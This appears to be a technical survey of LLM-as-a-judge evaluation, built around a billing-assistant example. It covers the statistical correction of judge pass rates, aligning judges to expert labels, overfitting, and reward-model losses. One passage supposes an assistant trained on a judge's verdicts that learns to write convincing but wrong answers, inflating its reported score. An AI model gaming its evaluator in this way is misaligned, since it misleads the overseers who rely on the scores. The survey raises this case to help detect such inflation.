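The form of the rubric may explain some of the difference from PRBench. GPT-4o had to award up to 30 points for the use of legal provisions as a whole, without a separate check for whether each article existed and applied. The judges in PRBench answered many narrow questions that an expert had written for each task. The billing assistant's polite apology for a correct charge would probably fare as the Polish drafts did if a judge graded it for "quality". It would be more likely to fail if the judge had to check the charge against the account record.

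### Experts and the people they serve

An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found that LLM judges were closer to laypeople than to experts. The experts were ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 requests in its own field, each with one answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer. GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose between the same pairs of answers, and so did ten laypeople per field.

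| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with laypeople | 80% | 80% |

The judge agreed with psychologists 60% of the time, only 10 points above what random choice between two options would give. Telling it to act as an expert slightly raised its agreement with experts and lowered its agreement with laypeople to 76%. As a measure of judges, the study now has mostly historical value because GPT-4 is several generations old, but its finding about people still holds. Experts and laypeople must often have preferred different answers, since both groups saw the same pairs and the same judge agreed with laypeople much more often.

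The experts' reasons suggest why. They objected to errors that a layperson would be unlikely to notice, such as a misleading claim about carbohydrates. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. The judge tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts often wanted less detail because too much could overwhelm a client. Szymanski and colleagues suspected that model developers had relied on lay raters in RLHF, which would make a judge's preferences more like a layperson's, but they did not test this.

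*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' written answers to medical questions with answers that language models wrote from scratch and with versions of the physicians' answers that models had rephrased. Human patients rated the texts for qualities such as clarity and tone, while the expert evaluation was simulated. No model surpassed the physicians on medical knowledge criteria, but patients consistently preferred the rephrased versions for clarity and emotional tone. Because no practicing physicians rated the texts, the result is only indirect evidence of how far doctors and patients differ. It does show that patients may prefer another version even when an answer is the best available on substance.

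High agreement with the billing company's specialists is therefore evidence about one kind of quality. To learn whether customers can follow a reply, the company has to ask them, and it should store their answers under a separate question instead of averaging them with the specialists' verdicts.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Once a team has settled whose verdicts count, it can use a judge that is far from perfect, as long as it knows how often the judge errs in each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen worked out in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs two properties of the judge:

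- Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly good replies that the judge passes.
- Specificity, q0, is the share of truly bad replies that the judge fails.

A team estimates both from a calibration set, meaning replies that people and the judge have both graded. Let θ be the true pass rate and p the pass rate that the judge reports. The judge's passes consist of good replies it rightly passes and bad replies it wrongly passes:

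p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If a judge has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, and 400 of 1,000 billing replies are good, the judge passes 360 of the good replies and 180 of the 600 bad ones, for a measured pass rate of 54%. The formula corrects this to (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.6 = 40%, the actual share of good replies.

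Now suppose the company improves the assistant until 500 of 1,000 replies are good. The judge passes 450 of those and 150 of the rest, so it reports a pass rate of 60%. The true rate rose by 10 points but the reported rate rose by only 6, because the judge multiplies every difference by q0 + q1 − 1, which is 0.6 here. This judge overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above it. If 90% of replies were good, it would report 84%.

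The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because q1 and q0 are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where n is the number of replies that only the judge grades, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of good and bad replies in the calibration set:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

If the judge grades a very large number of replies, the first term is negligible. With 100 calibration labels of each kind, the second term is 0.36 × 0.21 / 100 = 0.000756 and the third is 0.16 × 0.09 / 100 = 0.000144. Their sum, 0.0009, divided by 0.36 is 0.0025. The standard error is the square root of this, or 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. The company can report that between roughly 30% and 50% of replies are good. Having the judge grade more replies will not narrow this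 range.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each of the two calibration counts, make a similar addition to the judge-only data, and shift the center of the interval slightly. In their simulations with this same judge, 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the turning point. They also tried the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of six models were all inaccurate, and the correction brought the average error close to zero.

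### How many calibration labels, and of which kind

Halving the interval takes four times as many labels, so a margin of 5 points would need about 400 good and 400 bad replies. The original 200 labels would also give a margin of about 5 points if a better judge raised q0 from 0.7 to 0.9. Experiments on building judges can test whether expert labels improve a judge that much.

Bad replies are usually the scarce ones. If the billing specialists settle on 160 passes and 40 failures, the company has only 40 traces from which to estimate how many failures the judge catches. An estimate of 70% would then have a margin of 14 points either way. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot of about ten replies of each kind and then dividing the rest of the budget according to the judge's errors:

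m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

In the example, this means about 119 bad and 81 good replies instead of 100 of each, which reduces the margin from 9.8 points to 9.3. That gain is too small to justify much effort here, but it grows as the judge's two error rates get further apart.

A company with 200 expert verdicts could also ignore the judge and count the passes. If the 200 replies were a random sample of the traffic, the margin of error at a true pass rate of 40% would be about 7 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues calculated when using the judge is better than counting expert passes alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the judge helps when the true pass rate is between roughly 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini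 was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The comparison slightly understates the judge's value, because the company will want a new figure for every version of the assistant. Counting passes by hand takes 200 new verdicts each time, whereas the correction can reuse the old calibration labels as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference and changes in the data

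Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sources differently. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the human pass rate minus the judge's on the calibration set. Suppose the calibration set is a random sample of the traffic, and people pass 40% of it while the judge passes 54%. The difference is −14 points, which corrects the judge's 54% on the large set to the true rate of 40%.

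The method uses the labels efficiently, but the difference it adds depends on the mix of good and bad replies in the calibration set. If the company builds that set from 100 good and 100 bad replies, people rate 50% of the replies good and the judge rates 60% good, so the difference is only −10 percentage points and the estimate becomes 44%. The correction for sensitivity and specificity still gives 40%, because it measures the judge's accuracy on good and bad replies separately.

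The table compares the approaches for the same judge, a true pass rate of 40%, 200 expert labels and a very large number of judge verdicts.

| Method | Labels from a random sample | 100 good and 100 bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 54% | 54% |
| Expert labels alone | 40%, give or take 7 | 50%, wrong |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40%, give or take 6 | 44%, wrong |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 40%, give or take 9 | 40%, give or take 10 |

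Prediction-powered inference is the best of these choices when the labels are a fresh random sample. The correction that Lee and colleagues favor is safer when the labels are old or the team picked them for a purpose, as is true of most collections of expert labels.

Lee and colleagues' claim that it remains unbiased under distribution shift covers only a change in the share of good replies, provided that the judge still passes 90% of the good ones and catches 70% of the bad ones. They acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change those rates. In the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with people on the validity of medical concepts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts, which suggests how large such a change can be.

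The billing company may run into this problem because its 200 traces include many borderline replies, on which a judge probably errs more often than on ordinary ones. Suppose the judge catches 70% of the failures in those traces but 90% of the failures in everyday traffic. If 80% of everyday replies are good, the judge will report 74%, and the correction will change that to 73%, which is further from the true rate. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups of replies, such as short and long ones, and correcting within each group. This takes more labels, because every group needs its own good and bad examples.

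### When the human verdict is itself in doubt

This arithmetic treats the human verdict as the truth, as Lee and colleagues openly say. They also assume that people either do not disagree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Suppose a judge reproduces the first billing specialist's verdicts perfectly. Measured against the second specialist's verdicts, it passes 144 of 160 good replies and catches 24 of 40 bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity only 0.6. Neither number shows which specialist is right. The formula's "true" pass rate is the rate at which the chosen specialist would pass replies, including those about refunds on day 31. If that specialist's criteria drifted during labeling, some of the judge's apparent errors will be disagreements with verdicts that the specialist would now reverse.

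Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, make a more general version of this objection. They borrow the idea of convergent validity from social science. A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with another measure of the same thing. A judge that agrees with people has this kind of validity, but the people's verdicts must themselves be valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they often are, because evaluations of generated text have long used vague criteria and given annotators poor instructions. Researchers who tested judges then added further inconsistencies. In a well-known collection of summaries, people had rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries at once. Later studies asked judges to rate one summary at a time on other scales, sometimes with a different definition of fluency or none, and still treated the human ratings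 as the standard.

The objection is weaker where a record can settle the matter, as it can for the two charges, than for tone, empathy and other qualities that nobody can look up. In both cases, agreement does not reveal shared mistakes. If both specialists misremember the refund policy and the judge learned the policy from their comments, all three will agree on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues add that a judge from the same model family as the assistant may overlook the assistant's typical errors. The specialists would catch some of those errors, but only if the calibration set contains them.

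A judge's agreement with experts is also measured on replies from before the assistant was tuned to pass the judge. Suppose the billing company trains its assistant on the judge's verdicts, and the assistant learns to write wrong answers that sound more convincing. The judge still passes 90% of good replies but now catches only 50% of bad ones. If the true pass rate has stayed at 40%, the judge passes 66% of replies, and the correction using the old error rates gives 60%. The company would announce a gain of 20 points although the true pass rate had not changed. To detect the error, its specialists would have to label a new sample of replies from the trained assistant.

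## Experiments that build judges from expert labels

The billing company's judge passes 90% of good replies but catches only 70% of bad ones. The company can use its specialists' labels to reduce those errors as well as to measure them. In published experiments, a few dozen labeled outputs have often corrected a judge that applied a rubric differently from the experts. Most of these experiments are small, though, and the makers of the tools ran some of the most encouraging ones. A judge also tends to agree more with the labels it learned from than with new ones.

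### Examples and rewritten prompts

The simplest method is to put labeled examples into the judge's prompt. The billing company could add the apology about the two charges, marked as a failure, and a few other graded replies. The examples need only the specialists' verdicts, but they can also include the reasons. Software can search for the examples that make the judge agree most with the experts. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested a search that adds, removes or swaps one example at a time and keeps the changes that help. Early on, it also keeps some changes that make the results worse, so that it doesn't stop at the first fairly good set.

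Automatic prompt optimizers can also rewrite the instructions. Three well-known ones are part of DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of language models.

- MIPROv2 has a language model draft several instructions, and it collects examples by checking outputs against the labels, as *PrefPO* (2026) explains. It then searches for the best combination of instructions and examples, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.
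- SIMBA runs the judge on small batches of labeled outputs. At each step it adds a new rule to the prompt or updates the examples, based on what happened in those runs.
- GEPA has a language model read records of the judge's work and propose a revised prompt. It keeps several prompts in play, including some that do best on only part of the labeled outputs, and gives the promising ones a fuller test.

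All three need labels because they work by raising a score, and a judge's score is its agreement with the experts. GEPA can also use written feedback on mistakes, so the specialists' reasons could help it. For example, if the judge had wrongly passed several replies that promised refunds of upgrade charges, GEPA might add an instruction to check the account record for a change of plan.

Automatically rewriting a judge's prompt does not reliably improve its agreement with experts. Darshan and Divekar (2026) tested this in *When Gradients Collide*, using 160 news summaries for tuning and 480 for testing. Experts had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In their optimizer, TextGrad, one model criticizes the judge's scores, a second turns the criticisms into suggested edits, and a third rewrites the prompt. In six of ten setups, no rewritten prompt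 beat the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5". The largest gain came from tuning a separate prompt for each criterion, which raised the average rank correlation with the experts from 0.274 to 0.305.

When Darshan and Divekar put the best instructions for all four criteria into a single prompt, the correlation fell to 0.220, lower than with the untuned prompt. Their judge was a small model. A stronger one gained more from tuning, but it also gained most when they tuned one criterion at a time. If the billing company wants grades for accuracy, policy and tone, it should probably build a separate judge for each.

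Using a stronger model may improve a judge more than writing a better prompt. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA and 200 labeled items to improve Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for spotting made-up citations, then tested it on 831 other items. The new prompt helped, but Claude Opus 4.7 with the original prompt caught far more made-up citations at a similar false-alarm rate.

### MemAlign

MemAlign, which Databricks developed, is the default method for aligning a judge in MLflow. Databricks' *MemAlign* describes two stores of information, which it calls semantic and episodic memory. The process has four steps:

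1. Experts grade some outputs and explain their verdicts.
2. A language model turns the explanations into general guidelines.
3. MemAlign saves individual cases, especially ones that the judge got wrong.
4. For each new output, the judge receives its original rubric, all the guidelines, and the saved cases most similar to that output.

One of Databricks' examples resembles the billing company's. A customer complains about two charges, and a support bot explains them and says that one will be reversed within a week. A generic judge passes the reply. The expert fails it because it is correct but cold, and wants it to open with reassurance. MemAlign would turn that comment into a guideline for other support replies and could retrieve the case when another customer reports a double charge.

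Written guidelines also make it easier to update a judge when an expert changes their mind. Suppose the billing specialist's "no apology" comments have produced a guideline that every reply should apologize. If the specialist later decides that only the company's mistakes call for an apology, the team can delete or overwrite the old comments, and MemAlign updates its memory, but someone still has to notice that the comments are out of date.

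The main benchmark of MemAlign is the developer's own. Databricks compared it with MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA on tasks such as checking answers to financial questions, detecting unsupported claims and choosing between two answers. The collection included safety labels by medical experts from Flo Health, a health app company. Each judge learned from up to 50 examples and then graded the rest of the dataset. On ten criteria from a public benchmark for judges, the costs were very different:

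| | MemAlign | The three optimizers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of alignment | About $0.03 | $1 to $5 |
| Time for alignment | About 40 seconds | 9 to 85 minutes |
| Accuracy on examples already seen | Often above 90% | Often in the 70s or 80s |
| Accuracy on new examples | Better on answer correctness, close to a tie elsewhere | |

MemAlign's lead on seen examples is unsurprising, because it can look up the saved case, but it is still useful to a team that doesn't want a corrected mistake to come back. The billing company, however, needs a judge for replies that nobody has graded, where MemAlign's advantage was mostly in price and speed. Databricks ran GEPA on its "light" budget setting, so a longer search might have done better, at a higher cost. MemAlign also adds 0.8 to 1 second to every later judgement because it has to search its memory, a delay that a company grading all its traffic would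 notice.

Databricks also compared verdicts against written reasons on one criterion, whether a model interprets technical jargon correctly. Reasons alone worked slightly better than verdicts alone with five or fewer examples, but the gap narrowed with more examples. This weak evidence suggests that a specialist who has time to review only a few traces should explain each verdict.

### Adjusting the judge's scores

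A team can also leave the prompt alone and correct the score that comes out. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, do this with regression. The judge first writes a rationale and gives a score, b. A language model converts the rationale into a vector, φ, which is a long list of numbers that represents its content. The regression then predicts the human score:

predicted score = θ · φ + w × b + c

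Here θ holds one weight for each number in the vector, w is the weight on the judge's own score, and c is a constant. Training chooses these values to minimize the squared difference between the formula's scores and the experts' scores, plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because the vector may contain many more numbers than the team has labels. If θ and c are zero and w is 1, the formula returns the judge's original score, so the method can in principle do at least as well as that judge. Another version predicts the probability of each verdict, such as pass or fail. The experts supply only scores, since the judge writes the reasons.

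On summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, regression with 859 labels cut a judge's mean squared error from 6.35 to 2.63, and 86 labels were enough to beat the original judge. But the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones barely moved, from 0.317 to 0.323. With a correlation that low, giving every summary the average human score would have produced a mean squared error of about 2.9 or less. The regression therefore mostly moved the judge's scores closer to the typical human score and hardly improved its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. On another set of human ratings, the correlation rose more, from 0.197 to 0.295.

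*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a simpler correction, which adjusts the judge's scores to match the distribution of a small set of human scores. If the judge gives 4 or more to most replies and the experts do so for only a few, the correction pulls the high scores down. It changes how harsh the judge is overall, but it can't move a wrongly praised reply below one that the judge scored lower.

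### Training the judge

Soft prompt tuning is a light form of training. A language model converts text into vectors before processing it, and soft prompt tuning places extra vectors, which correspond to no actual words, in front of the text. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used 32 extra vectors. The judge receives them with the rubric and the reply, and predicts a score. Training adjusts the vectors to bring the prediction closer to the human score, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each criterion and each model needs its own set of vectors. The experts supply only scores, but the team needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

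Janusko and colleagues trained soft prompts for four models on 9,615 shopping chatbot replies that people had scored for bias, toxicity and personalization, and tested them on 1,941 others. Agreement with the human scores improved for all four models on all three criteria. The best model, which is small enough for a company to run itself, beat two hosted GPT models on every criterion. However, the GPT models had only a short rubric, and longer instructions made a large difference in this study. Giving the best small model the full guideline written for human annotators raised its agreement on toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757 without any training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Soft prompts did even better, but a company that already has a written guideline should try giving it to the model first.

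The toxicity prompts also improved every model on ToxiGen, a separate collection of short texts, although the best agreement was only 0.619. The training data was almost fifty times the size of the billing company's 200 traces, so the result is weak evidence about how well 200 labels would work.

To fine-tune a judge, the team shows the model an output, has it predict the expert's score, and adjusts the judge's own weights to make the right score more likely. The team can also train it on written evaluations to teach it to explain its grades. In the comparison by Sahoo and colleagues, a fine-tuned judge matched the human score exactly on 27.5% of the summaries, compared with 22.9% for the best regression, and had a higher correlation with human scores, at 0.370. Regression had lower squared error and took at most about a tenth of the training time. On a large set of AI-generated preferences,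 with 8,390 training examples, fine-tuning was clearly better. The journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), claims only that regression is competitive with a specialized form of fine-tuning.

The table below compares the methods. Its last column gives the number of labels used in this section's experiments. For regression and fine-tuning, this number includes only human ratings.

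| Method | What changes | What experts supply | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The prompt | Verdicts, with optional reasons | 20 to 500 |
| Prompt optimizers | The prompt | Verdicts, with reasons useful for GEPA | Up to 500 |
| MemAlign | Guidelines and retrieved cases | Verdicts, reasons or both | Up to 50 |
| Regression | The final score | Scores | 86 and up |
| Soft prompt tuning | 32 added vectors | Scores | 9,615 |
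| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Scores, with optional written evaluations | 859 and up |

None of these methods needs the specialists' corrected answers. MLflow's alignment feature does not support judges that compare an output with an expectation, according to Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback*.

### Fifty notebooks from Genie Code

The most complete example of a team aligning judges for its own product comes from Databricks, whose Genie Code assistant writes machine learning notebooks, documents that combine code, results and explanations. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues describe nine judges, each scoring one dimension of a notebook, such as how it trains a model or handles missing data. The scores are 1 (bad), 2 (average) and 3 (good). Human experts graded 50 notebooks with the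 same rubrics and gave a short reason for each score.

Before alignment, the judges were within 0.10 points of the experts on average for four of the dimensions, but four others had errors of 0.4 or more. The judges were generally too lenient. For instance, they accepted training code that ran without errors but made no sense.

Nosov and colleagues then tested MemAlign with four-fold cross-validation. They divided the notebooks into four groups, aligned a judge on three of them, and had it grade the fourth. After four rounds, every notebook had a grade from a judge that had not seen its labels. Each judge learned from only 37 or 38 notebooks, so the post's figure of about 50 labeled examples slightly overstates what the method needed. Error fell significantly on three dimensions:

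| Dimension | Error before | Error after | Reduction | Reduction without retrieved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.438 | 0.294, not significant |
| Data imputation (filling in missing values) | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.421 | None |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the judges had MemAlign's guidelines but not its saved cases. The judges did worse on nearly every dimension without the cases. Nosov and colleagues had expected the cases to do harm, because 50 varied notebooks seemed too few to contain a close match for a new one. On experiment logging, where the original judge had been almost perfect, the guidelines alone raised the error from 0.062 to 0.396. General rules drawn from a few comments can evidently mislead a judge when it has no examples of how to apply them.

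Data exploration, the fourth dimension with a large initial error, did not improve. Its error rose by 0.130, which is within the range of chance. The experts had disagreed with each other most on this dimension, and removing the saved cases may even have helped. The billing specialists' verdicts on day-31 refunds would cause the same trouble, because if one saved case approves a refund and another refuses it, the judge has no basis for choosing between them.

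The study's confidence intervals are too narrow. Nosov and colleagues calculated them with the bootstrap, drawing 100 notebooks at random from the 50, with repeats, and doing this 10,000 times to see how much the average error varied. Bootstrap samples should be the same size as the original set. An average over 100 notebooks varies √(50/100), or about 0.71, times as much as an average over 50, so the correct intervals are about 1.4 times as wide. For data exploration, the reported interval for the change runs from 0.33 worse to 0.09 better, while the corrected one would run from about 0.41 worse to 0.18 better.

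The improvement in model training remains after this correction. Even with the most erratic errors that fit the reported averages, the interval would extend about 0.34 on either side of the 0.5 gain, so it stays above zero. There is less evidence for the data imputation result. Its errors of 0.474 and 0.053 match 9/19 and 1/19, or 18/38 and 2/38, which suggests that only 19 or 38 of the notebooks had missing values to handle. If it was 19, the reported 89% reduction is a drop from nine points of error in total to one. The gain is probably real, but the percentage could easily be quite different on another set of notebooks. For imputation, the comparison without retrieved cases is also slightly inexact, because it started from an error of 0.455 instead of 0.474.

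A Databricks team tested MemAlign, the company's own method, on one of the company's own products and did not compare it with anything simpler. The judges were too lenient, so a regression or an instruction to grade more strictly might have achieved part of the improvement. Still, the billing company is in the same situation, with a real product, a few dozen expert grades with reasons, and judges that miss problems the experts notice.

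### Judges that fit their own labels

A small test set can make a modest change look important. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) built a judge for an assistant that helps chemists at AstraZeneca design molecules. Five experts scored 30 of the assistant's answers on four dimensions. The researchers drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of the answers and tested the judge on the other ten. Its agreement with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where an exact match counts as 1 and a score one step away counts as 0.5.

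Ten answers with four scores each give 40 scores, so the gain amounts to about five scores moving one step closer to the experts' scores. The experts gave the same score only 82% of the time when they scored the same answers twice. The examples may well have helped, but a different ten answers could have shown no gain or a much larger one.

The changes that brought the judge closer to the experts may also not all have been improvements. The original judge was stricter than the experts about completeness, often because a table lacked a column. In two of those cases, an expert had noted the same omission and still called the answer complete. Aligning the judge with the experts means training it to ignore the missing column, which would be a mistake if chemists need that column and the experts were being generous.

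An optimizer that tries more prompts is more likely to find one that fits its labels by luck. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, developed at LinkedIn, that writes and runs code to analyze a judge's errors before rewriting its prompt. The agent can also find problems in the labels. While improving a judge for a recruiting assistant, it found that people had passed some answers with meaningless locations, such as a place within commuting distance of the "US/EMEA".

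For this assistant, Lu and colleagues had 94 labeled rows for analyzing errors and 130 for choosing among prompts. SPEAR beat GEPA on average over seven runs on each of three judges, but those scores came from the same 130 rows it had used to choose its prompts. The researchers then tuned on half of the 130 rows and tested on the other half. SPEAR still led on two of the judges. On the third, which checks the type of employment, its kappa fell from 0.820 on the tuning half to 0.377 on the test half, where GEPA's prompt scored 0.691. Lu and colleagues report this as a sign of overfitting. They estimate the uncertainty of a single result on about 130 rows at roughly 0.17 either way, and the uncertainty would be larger on half as many rows.

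People can overfit a prompt by hand as well. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, needed a judge to check whether generated sentences matched the facts supplied to the model. They scored 540 sentences themselves and repeatedly revised a DeepSeek judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to theirs. Then they scored 108 new sentences and tested five judges with the final prompt.

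| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning sentences | Weighted kappa, 108 new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |

The new sentences were evidently no harder, since the other four judges did about as well on them as before. Only the judge that the researchers had tuned the prompt for did much worse, and they suspect overfitting. The choice of judge also affected their conclusion about whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. DeepSeek's scores showed an effect more than three times as large as Kimi's. Without a held-out set, the 540 labels would have given the researchers little reason to doubt the larger effect.

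### When the mix of replies changes

A judge can pass a test on held-out labels and still do worse later if those labels come from the same period as the tuning data. Kleinkop and colleagues simulated this with streams of 500 shopping chatbot replies, each with a human score. They abruptly changed the mix of good and bad replies after the 214th reply, and retuned the judge at intervals using only the replies it had already graded.

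In the streams that began with low-scoring replies, one method, which has a language model write and test new rubrics, cut a GPT judge's error by 58% before the change. Immediately after the change, the error was 12% larger than with the original, untuned prompt, but by the end of the stream, after more retuning, it was 25% smaller. Gains shrank after the change for all twelve combinations of method and judge in the study, though by the end all twelve again had lower error than the untuned prompt. No method was best for both judge models.

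The billing company could cause such a change itself by tuning the judge on its hand-picked traces and then running it on ordinary traffic, where failures are rarer. In the simulation, retuning as soon as recent errors passed a threshold worked better than retuning on a fixed schedule. But Kleinkop and colleagues gave the judge an accurate human score immediately after every reply, and no company has specialists who can do that.

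### How many labels are enough

MLflow's *Judge Alignment* requires only ten traces that both the judge and a person have graded, and recommends that passes and failures each make up at least 30%. Databricks says that 50 to 100 traces give better results than ten and advises experts to explain their ratings. Only 20% of the billing company's traces are failures (40 of 200), so it would have to leave out some passes or find more failures to reach 30%.

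These label counts are reasonable for changing how a judge behaves. In Databricks' own benchmark, judges visibly improved after two to ten examples, and the Genie Code judges needed fewer than 40 notebooks to correct large errors on criteria that the experts applied consistently. Regression needed 86 ratings to beat an uncorrected judge, and the improvement came mostly from fixing the judge's scale. There is much less evidence that a few dozen labels can produce a good soft prompt or a good fine-tuned judge.

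The two pages also describe the gain from alignment differently. According to MLflow, alignment reduces false positives and negatives by 30 to 50%, while according to Databricks' guide, it improves agreement with people by 30 to 50%. For a judge that agrees with experts on 80% of traces, the first claim means a rise to between 86% and 90%, while the second, taken literally, means more than 100%. Neither page describes an experiment behind its figure, so the billing company should measure its own gain.

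It takes more labels to measure a judge's improvement than to produce it. Suppose the company aligns its judge on half of the 200 traces and tests it on the other half, which contains about 20 failures. The old judge catches 14 of them, and the new one catches the same 14 plus four more, which is the rise from 70% to 90% that the company wanted. But if the two judges were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four differences favored the new one.

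Four-fold cross-validation makes better use of the same labels, because all 40 failures serve as test cases. If the new judges catch 36 of them and the old judge catches 28, and the new judges again catch every failure the old one caught, luck would produce that result only one time in 256. The new judges' 90% catch rate would still have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Because each fold produces a different judge, cross-validation tests the procedure for building judges rather than any one judge. If the company then aligns a final judge on all 200 traces, it needs new labels to test that judge directly.

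The company should keep all the traces from one customer in the same fold. Otherwise, a judge could be built using a customer's first complaint and tested on the second, which would inflate its score. If the company tries several methods and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be partly luck, so it needs to test the chosen method on a separate set of labels that it didn't use to choose.

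MLflow and Databricks both supply code that compares the old and new judges on test traces, but their instructions don't tell the user to keep those traces out of the alignment. This matters a great deal with MemAlign, because a judge with a test trace in its memory can retrieve the expert's verdict on it. A team that adds every newly graded trace to the memory will soon have no labels left that the judge hasn't already seen.

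## The theory of turning a label into a training objective

The labels that align a judge can also train a reward model or the assistant itself. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, so a team needs a formula that turns each label into a loss. The form of the label limits which formulas the team can use. The billing company's 400 verdicts consist of 320 passes and 80 failures.

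| What the specialists supplied | Number | What it can train |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answers | 80 | The assistant, by imitation |
| Pass/fail verdicts | 400 | A classifier that serves as a reward model, or the assistant through Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) |
| Failed answers paired with their corrections | 80 pairs | A Bradley-Terry reward model, or the assistant through direct preference optimization (DPO) |
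| Written reasons | 400 | The assistant, by way of a rubric that scores its new answers |

In the formulas below, x is the model's entire input, including the customer's question, the account record and the retrieved documents, and y is a reply. The policy assigns each possible reply a probability, π(y | x). All logarithms are natural.

### Imitating the corrections

Supervised tuning trains the assistant to reproduce the corrected answers. If y* is the specialist's correction, the loss is

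loss = −log π(y* | x)

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this loss is a sum over the tokens in the correction. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. The formula weights all tokens equally, so the "not" in "we do not owe you a refund" counts no more than a word in the greeting, even though it decides whether the reply is right.

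In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyze the same kind of record, in which a user edits a model's draft. They warn that an edit may fix only some of the draft's faults, and a model trained to imitate the edit will copy the rest. A team can instead assume only that the edit is better than the draft, which gives a preference pair, or treat a larger edit as a sign of a worse draft and train a model to predict edit size. Edit size would be a poor guide to how serious a billing error is, because inserting "not" into a false promise takes one edit, while softening a correct but cold reply may take fifty.

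A correction can also contain facts that x does not. If a specialist looked up a price change in a system that the assistant can't access, imitating the correction trains the assistant to state prices without evidence.

### Classifying single answers

A classifier can learn directly from the pass/fail verdicts. It gives each reply a score s(x, y) and converts the score into a probability of passing with the logistic function σ:

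p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The cross-entropy loss compares that probability with the verdict t, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

loss = −[t × log p + (1 − t) × log(1 − p)]

If the classifier gives a reply an 80% chance of passing, the loss is 0.22 when the specialist passed it and 1.61 when the specialist failed it. A classifier that answered 80% for every billing reply would have an average loss of 0.50, because 80% of the verdicts are passes. The company should check that its classifier's average loss is clearly below 0.50 on traces the classifier has not seen.

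The score s can then serve as the reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) defend this use in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, arguing that a reward model only has to rank better replies above worse ones and does not need accurate probabilities. The classifier's score also has a meaningful zero, at which a reply is as likely to pass as to fail.

### One Bradley-Terry step

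The standard reward model for preference pairs uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

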